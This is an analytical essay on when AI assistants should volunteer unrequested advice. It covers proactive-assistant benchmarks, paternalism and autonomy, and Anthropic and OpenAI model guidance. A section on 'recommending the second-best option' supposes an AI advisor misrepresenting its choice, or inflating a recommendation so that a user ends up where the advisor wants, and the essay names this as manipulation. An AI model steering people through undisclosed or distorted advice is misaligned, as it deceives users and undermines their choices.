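*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different substitute for disagreement, a breakdown in the group's work. It distinguishes eight kinds, including conflicts, forgotten constraints, circular discussions and commitments made before anyone has resolved the risks. The assistant first looks for a breakdown, then decides whether it needs a response, because the group may already be dealing with it. If the breakdown does need a response, the assistant follows instructions for that kind of problem, such as reminding the group of its budget limit.

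The test set contains 3,244 moments, half labelled as moments to speak and half as moments to stay silent. Most come from real meetings and public discussions of software problems, and 800 are synthetic. Language models proposed the labels, and two doctoral students reviewed the unclear cases. Another language model then judged the assistants' behaviour.

With GPT-5.4, ProACT spoke at 39.3% of the moments labelled for silence, while an ordinary chat assistant spoke at all of them. The judge rated ProACT's behaviour at these moments appropriate 89.6% of the time, and the chat assistant's 65.2%. However, the chat assistant's role was to produce the next message, so it was a weak baseline. A better comparison would be the same model with a simple instruction to write nothing if it had nothing useful to add.

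The judge also often disagreed with the labels. It approved of 65.2% of the chat assistant's messages at moments labelled for silence. When ProACT stayed silent at moments labelled for speaking, the judge approved 83.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that participants were often already solving the problem in those cases. That may be true, but the labels, the judge or both are still unreliable about timing. PITCH suggests one reason, since even the people in a conversation often disagree about it.

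A test with equal numbers of moments to speak and to stay silent makes the problem look easier than it is. The published figures imply that ProACT spoke at about 72% of the moments labelled for speaking and about 39% of those labelled for silence. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 turns in a real meeting call for an intervention. At the same rates, the assistant would speak at 36 of those turns and at 373 others, so fewer than one in ten of its messages would come when one was needed.

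### Giving the group time to correct itself

*Jarvis* (Hiraki et al., 2026) makes the problem easier to test by restricting what the assistant may comment on. The assistant, Jarvis, reads a document and then joins a spoken meeting about it. It speaks only if someone gets a fact from the document wrong or the group can't find one. This restores a direct comparison between what people say and the document's contents.

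Timing matters more in speech than in chat because people can put off reading a message but not hearing an interruption. Jarvis therefore gives the group a chance to correct itself. It looks for errors and unanswered questions, then checks whether someone has already resolved them. It normally proceeds only after detecting the same problem twice. It must then find a sentence in the document to support its answer and wait for a pause before speaking.

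Oh and colleagues tested Jarvis on synthetic conversations about 180 research papers, with 4,320 planted events. In one, a speaker says an app received 207 reviews about accessibility, then corrects the number to 203 two turns later. Jarvis stays silent. In another, both speakers carry on with a wrong figure, and Jarvis corrects it and gives the page.

| Event | What Jarvis should do | How often it did |
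|---|---|---|
| Nobody can answer a question | Speak | 91% |
| Nobody corrects an error | Speak | 77% |
| The speakers correct an error themselves | Stay silent afterwards | 97% |
| Someone answers the question | Stay silent | 97% |

When Jarvis didn't wait or check for corrections, it interrupted 80% of speakers' self-corrections. But waiting also contributed to 44 of the 166 cases where it wrongly ignored an error, because it never detected the problem a second time. Difficulty recognising facts from a different paper accounted for 117 of the 166.

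The synthetic conversations suit this gate well because, when the speakers don't correct an error, the script has them build on it for the next two turns, which gives Jarvis a second chance to detect it. In a real meeting, someone may state a wrong figure once and move on. In live video meetings with 23 people, Jarvis acted on 52 of 84 planted errors. People corrected another 10 first, so Jarvis caught 70% of the remaining 74. Speech-recognition errors also made the live task harder. Of 164 interventions Jarvis prepared, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right and one was wrong.

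The participants also tried a version that raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak. Ten preferred this version, five preferred Jarvis to speak directly, and eight said it depended. They rated the hand-raising version as less intrusive, but everyone tried it second and may have got used to Jarvis by then. Participants usually gave permission within seconds, but one time in ten they took more than 50 seconds, by which time a correction may no longer be relevant.

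### Interruption budgets

All of these tests treat one interruption as about as costly as another. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, put a price on each one. Their work concerns questions that an AI agent asks while it carries out a task for someone, such as exchanging an order. The total attention cost is

A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)],

where the sum runs over the questions q. Each question costs 1 for the interruption, plus an effort cost e between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to understand and answer, plus an avoidability cost w between 0 and 1. Avoidability is high if the user has already given the answer, the agent could look it up, or the task doesn't need it. A language model rates both. The utility of the whole session is

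U = R − λA,

where R is the task reward, from 0 to 1, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost.

Suppose λ is 0.03. A clear question about a preference that only the user knows might have an effort score of 0.2 and an avoidability score of 0.1, for a total of 1.3. It is worth asking if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.039. An equally clear question to the same user about a price on the product page might have an avoidability score of 0.9, for a total of 2.1. It would have to raise the expected reward by more than 0.063, which it can't do if the agent could have looked up the price.

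To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their answers about as well (73.6%), so avoidable questions seem to bother people more than questions that are hard to read.

Zhang and colleagues then gave eight models customer-service tasks with simulated users and limited them to one, two or three questions per task. This combines the budget approach from the chess example with a penalty for asking.

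| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

The paper's headline figure is that agents kept 86% to 94% of their reward, but this includes all the reward they could earn without asking. The last column better shows what agents lose under the limits. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on λ. A limit of three questions is better than no limit for users who would give up more than about 0.02 of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost.

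Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. Having an agent review each question before asking it reduced the cost by a further 13% under the same limit, but only if the agent kept a record of what the user had already said. Without that record, the review removed good questions as readily as bad ones. The models also differed widely in how well they chose their questions. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 percentage points of reward from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

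A designer can't apply these numbers directly to advice, because a good question seeks information that only the user has, while good advice tells the user something that the assistant knows and they don't. An agent that asks a question also carries out the task itself once it has the answer, whereas advice achieves nothing if the user ignores it.

The formula could still work for advice if avoidability were defined differently. For the grant application, a warning about the £50,000 limit would be avoidable if the researcher already knew the limit or was going to check it before submitting. The assistant would have to estimate how likely that is from what the researcher has read and written. Rating the avoidability of a question is easier, because the agent can search the conversation to see whether the user has already answered it.

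## Human autonomy when the advice is right

Suppose the assistant warns the researcher that the budget exceeds the funder's limit. The researcher says they know and will deal with it later, but the assistant mentions it again the next morning. The second warning is as accurate as the first and takes two seconds to read, yet many people would object to it. They would probably feel that the assistant was treating their decision as unfinished until they agreed with the assistant. Their objection is about autonomy, so more accurate advice would not resolve it.

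### Autonomy and paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person. Autonomous people live by reasons and motives that they take as their own and that don't come from manipulation or other distorting forces. *Autonomy*, an encyclopedia article on ethics, adds that someone with this capacity can still make a decision that isn't autonomous, for example under coercion. A misleading message from an advisor could therefore make a single decision less autonomous, and years of relying on advice might weaken the capacity itself.

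*Updated Definition of Paternalism* (Dworkin, 2014) defines paternalism as interference with a person against their will on the grounds that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. Dworkin's examples include seat-belt laws and physicians who withhold information about a patient's condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a teacher who is less than honest with a student about the student's lack of philosophical ability. So paternalism can consist of saying too little as well as too much.

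### Can advice limit autonomy if people can ignore it?

One argument that correct advice doesn't undermine autonomy is that autonomous people act on reasons, so giving them reasons should help. A physician who dismisses an alert can still order what they wanted, and if the alert mentioned a poor kidney result, they have one more reason to consider.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic. This happens when the adviser distrusts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh the reasons, the advice conveys that distrust, and it intrudes on the other person's decision. Brewminate's *Respectful persuasion is a relay race not a solo sprint* retells one of Tsai's examples, in which a stranger eavesdrops on a couple's date and, when one of them goes to the restroom, tells the other, "You could do better." The stranger may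 be right, and the listener can ignore the remark, but the matter was none of the stranger's business.

It isn't clear that this applies to software, which may have no motives. But when an advisor speaks only if it predicts a mistake, anyone who knows the rule can infer from its advice that it expects the person to get this decision wrong. Constant advice doesn't imply this. Selective advice may therefore take up less of people's attention but be more likely to insult them.

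However, an advisor can expect a mistake without distrusting the person's judgment. If the blood result arrived after the physician began the order, the physician reasoned well from what they knew, and the alert gives them new information. Tsai's argument is much stronger against an alert that repeats a result the physician has already read, because repeating it suggests that they can't weigh it properly.

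*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, accepts that giving reasons can be disrespectful but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve what they believe or know. That could describe a recommendation that reaches a physician before they examine the patient and changes what they look for, even if the physician doesn't feel insulted.

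Advice that people can ignore leaves them free to choose, but it can still intrude on how they decide. This intrusion is much smaller than that of a seat-belt law, so it should need less justification.

### The argument for restraint

The case for staying silent even when the advice is right has four premises:

1. Competent adults have authority over their own affairs.
2. That authority includes deciding when they have thought about a question enough.
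3. Repeated unrequested correction burdens this authority, because each correction reopens a question that the person had closed.
4. Burdening someone's authority requires a better justification than being right about the question.

If all four are true, correctness alone doesn't justify speaking.

The first premise is familiar in liberal philosophy. Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that society may interfere with a person's liberty only for self-protection, never for that person's own good. But Mill was writing about compulsion, and in *On Liberty* he accepts a person's own good as a reason to argue with them, though not to force them. The premise also covers only people's own affairs, and a physician's order mainly concerns the patient.

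The third premise depends on the word "repeated" and on how the message appears. A pop-up that requires a written reason every time reopens a decision, while a line of text that disappears by itself barely does. The fourth premise seems right. Few people would think software was entitled to comment on their lunch every day, even if it was always right about what they should eat.

Still, this conclusion is modest, because a rule that weighs benefits against costs also treats correctness as insufficient, since correct advice can be redundant. Whether autonomy adds anything to such a rule depends on why paternalism is wrong. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two common arguments against it. One is that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. If that is the whole objection, a designer can include the harm in the advising cost. The other is that paternalism violates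 a right to autonomy whatever the consequences, and no advising cost, however high, can represent such a right. A right not to hear the same advice again after considering and rejecting it is much more plausible than an absolute right never to hear unwanted advice, which is hard to defend when someone's life is in danger.

### The argument against silence

Now suppose the software has the new kidney result but doesn't tell the physician, who hasn't seen it. Nobody has interfered with the physician's choice, but the physician wrongly believes the dose is safe. A choice is fully someone's own only if they know what they are choosing, so an advisor that withholds a fact they would care about also fails to respect that choice.

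*The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) makes a related point, that offering someone reasons in a moral disagreement is an essential way of recognising them as a rational agent. A forum post, *Giving unsolicited advice and criticism is a very good credible signal*, argues that unrequested criticism shows respect because the critic risks being disliked or thought stupid. The second argument doesn't apply to an AI advisor. Software risks nothing by sending an alert, so the physician can't infer respect from the alert.

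Withholding facts for people's own good is also hard to do well. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, notes that rational belief depends on all of a person's evidence, and that pieces of evidence interact in complex ways. Someone who manages other people's evidence for their benefit therefore has to know an unusual amount. Suppose the software hides the kidney result because it predicts that the physician will overreact and switch to a worse antibiotic. The physician also needs that result to choose a painkiller and to decide whether the patient can safely have a scan with contrast dye. Software that considered only the antibiotic would not account for the effect on those decisions.

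The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about verdicts and repetition and the second is about facts. An advisor can often satisfy both by stating the relevant fact once and leaving the conclusion to the person. They do conflict when someone has asked not to know something, like a diner who doesn't want to see calorie counts. The diner knows what kind of fact they are missing, so respecting their choice means keeping quiet.

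### A slip, a risk, a preference and a danger to others

Suppose a hiker enters a route into an app, then, while talking to a friend, turns left at a fork where the plan says right and doesn't notice. A message about the wrong turn doesn't go against the hiker's will, so by Dworkin's definition it isn't paternalism. Even stronger measures could be justified under *soft paternalism*, which Arneson describes as the view that restricting an action for someone's own good can be justified only if they did not choose it in a substantially voluntary way. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, lists ignorance among the usual factors that make an action less voluntary, along with intoxication and serious psychological disorders. A slip is a clear case for speaking up, and the argument for restraint doesn't apply, because the correction serves the hiker's own plan.

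Next, the hiker heads for an exposed ridge although a storm is forecast. Some hikers in this position haven't seen the forecast, while others have and want to go anyway. Suppose that of 100 such hikers, 30 don't know about the storm. After a message, 27 of these turn back and the other three overlook the message. The 70 who know carry on.

| | Hikers still heading for the ridge | Share who don't know about the storm |
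|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 100 | 30% |
| After one message | 73 | 4.1% |
| After two messages | 70.3 | 0.4% |

(The last row assumes that a second message also reaches nine in ten of those who don't know.)

If informing a hiker does three times as much good as a needless message does harm, the threshold is 25%, and the app should send one message. If it does 100 times as much good, the threshold is about 1%, and the app should send two. In both cases, a rule based on consequences soon stops the messages without a separate rule about autonomy.

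But this works only because a mistake is defined here as something the hiker would regret on learning the facts. If the designers decide that walking on a ridge in a storm is a mistake for anyone, the chance of a mistake stays at 100% after every dismissal. The app would then stop warning hikers only once its data showed that they ignore the warnings, and not out of respect for the hiker's decision. The argument for restraint therefore matters most when designers define what counts as a mistake.

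A difference in values is harder to recognise, because it is often mixed with a disagreement about facts. In *Identity Threat*, Cholbi describes Tina, whose younger sister Ursula is choosing a university. Tina loves her sister but doesn't entirely trust her judgment. She thinks Ursula prefers undemanding subjects to ones that would help her career and satisfy her more in the long run.

Suppose Ursula asks an AI assistant to compare the two universities on her list. She might want to know whether graduates of a harder course are more satisfied ten years later, which is a factual question. But it is up to her how much weight to give an easier three years against a better career. If she has seen the figures and still prefers the easier course, the assistant has nothing left to correct. It also can't be sure that the average graduate's satisfaction predicts hers.

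Finally, suppose the hiker heading for the ridge is a teacher with 20 pupils. The teacher knows the forecast, but the pupils haven't accepted the risk, so Mill's principle doesn't protect the teacher's choice. The app should warn the teacher even if the teacher finds it irritating, and a second message may be justified if the first had no effect. After that, repeating the warning will probably achieve little. Telling someone else, such as the school, may work better, but that goes beyond advice and needs much stronger evidence.

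The levofloxacin order is like this last case because the physician decides and the patient bears the risk. A physician can reasonably object that an alert is wrong, late or useless, but not that the dose is a private matter. The patient, however, has a claim to autonomy, and might accept some risk to the kidneys for a drug that works faster. The software can't account for that preference unless someone has asked the patient.

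### Recommending the second-best option

An advisor that considers how likely people are to follow its advice will sometimes recommend an option it rates second. Suppose a fitness app estimates that running five times a week would improve someone's health by 10 points, but the person has only a 20% chance of keeping it up. Walking three times a week would improve it by 6 points, and the person has a 70% chance of keeping that up. The expected benefits are 2.0 points for running and 4.2 for walking, so the app recommends walking.

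A health app might recommend walking because the user would probably abandon a more effective exercise within a fortnight. There is a good case for calling this considerate, since a plan that doesn't suit the person's habits isn't a good plan for them. But the user may think the app is recommending walking because it would do the most for their health. If the app presents walking as the most effective exercise, it gives them a false belief in order to change what they do, which is manipulation even if they end up healthier.

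The ethical problem is more obvious when people follow advice only partway. Suppose an investor holds 30% of their savings in shares, and an AI advisor estimates that 50% would be best. If the advisor expects the investor to move only a third of the way towards its recommendation, it has to recommend 90% to get them to 50%, since a third of the 60-point difference is 20 points. An investor who trusted the advice completely would take far more risk than the advisor considers wise.

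One difference between the two cases is whether the advice would still work if the advisor explained how it had chosen it. The walking plan probably would, because the user can agree that they are unlikely to keep running. But an investor who learned why the advisor had recommended 90% would choose 50%.

Disclosure also gives people a choice they didn't have before. The app could explain that running would do more good but few people with similar habits keep it up. A user who has just found a running partner can then choose to run, for a reason that isn't in the app's data. People may take walking less seriously once they know it is second best, but in this example adherence to walking could drop from 70% to about 33% before recommending walking became worse than recommending running. A general notice that "advice may be personalised" would not be enough, because users couldn't tell from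 it which option the app had rated first.

Disclosure matters even more when someone else bears the consequences. If software recommends a familiar treatment because it predicts that the physician would mismanage a newer, better one, the patient loses the better treatment without anyone deciding that they should. The software could instead report to the physician that the new treatment is better if the ward can manage it properly, and let the physician judge whether it can.

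### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In one example, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude notices others. Claude should point them out, because the user probably wants the whole program to work, but it should not necessarily fix them. In another example, the user wants the bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix it the user's way.

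Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve. They also don't treat holding back as automatically safe, since failing to help usually has a downside.

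OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it, and supporting agency as strengthening their ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

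These two values can conflict when a model thinks it knows what a person would want after more thought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". On this view, an advisor's prediction of someone's choice can be a reason to speak, but it doesn't give the advisor permission to act as if the person had agreed.

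The updated Spec has similar limits on what a model infers from a person's history. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, and that a model shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user wants this. If a hiker has always chosen sheltered routes but today asks for the ridge, the model should follow today's request. Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about how it used their data fully and accurately. A fitness app that followed these rules would have to admit, if asked, that it had recommended walking because of the user's record. But someone who doesn't suspect this won't ask, so the app should give the reason without being asked.

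In these examples, both developers broadly want the model to raise a concern and then leave the decision with the user. Their general approaches differ more. Askell and colleagues prefer good judgment to strict rules in most situations, while Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom and would otherwise have to judge moral questions on a very broad scale.

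Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. The answer is obvious for the angry email, because mentioning possible regret once does little harm. A harder case would be the third angry email in a week, after the user has told the assistant to stop commenting. The bug example also leaves open how minor a bug must be for Claude to keep quiet about it. In both examples the user has already asked the model for help, so a remark is more welcome than it would be from an assistant that watches the screen uninvited.

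These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules, with the developers' models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but a company that builds an advisor should still test how often the advisor volunteers concerns and whether it drops them when asked.

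### Would letting users set the threshold settle the matter?

If unwanted advice is wrong because it goes against a person's will, letting people choose how much advice they get should largely solve the problem. A physician who asks for an alert whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 25% has requested those alerts in advance. Language model developers already allow something similar. According to Constantin, most rules in the Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change.

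But people can choose well only if they know what a setting does. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, lowering the threshold from 50% to 25% quadrupled the alerts but caught 105 more mistakes. Seeing those figures lets a physician make an informed choice, which a slider between "fewer alerts" and "more alerts" doesn't. With only the slider, the physician will notice the needless alerts much more easily than the missed mistakes.

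A single threshold also applies to every kind of disagreement, so a hiker who is tired of hearing about quicker routes would have to raise the threshold for wrong turns too. Letting people choose a setting for each type of message would be better. The hiker could ask the app to report every departure from the planned route, mention each risk once and never comment on the choice of scenery.

People's instructions can also conflict over time. Suppose someone calmly asks an assistant on Sunday to warn them about angry emails even if they object. On Tuesday, furious with a colleague, they tell it to stop. A soft paternalist might side with the Sunday instruction because anger makes the Tuesday one less voluntary. That would require the assistant to judge when anger disqualifies a person's instructions, which comes close to deciding what they "really" want. The assistant could instead remind them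 once of their Sunday request and accept their answer. Someone who wants firmer protection could arrange in advance for any change to the setting to take effect only the next day.

Only the person a warning protects can waive it, so a physician should not be able to switch off alerts about dangerous doses. Anthropic's constitution lets *operators*, the companies that build products on Claude, prevent users from changing some of Claude's behaviour. A hospital could similarly keep the most serious alerts on and let physicians set the threshold for the rest. But a hospital that worries about lawsuits may want far more mandatory alerts than patients need, and patients would have no say in which alerts stay on or where physicians set the threshold.
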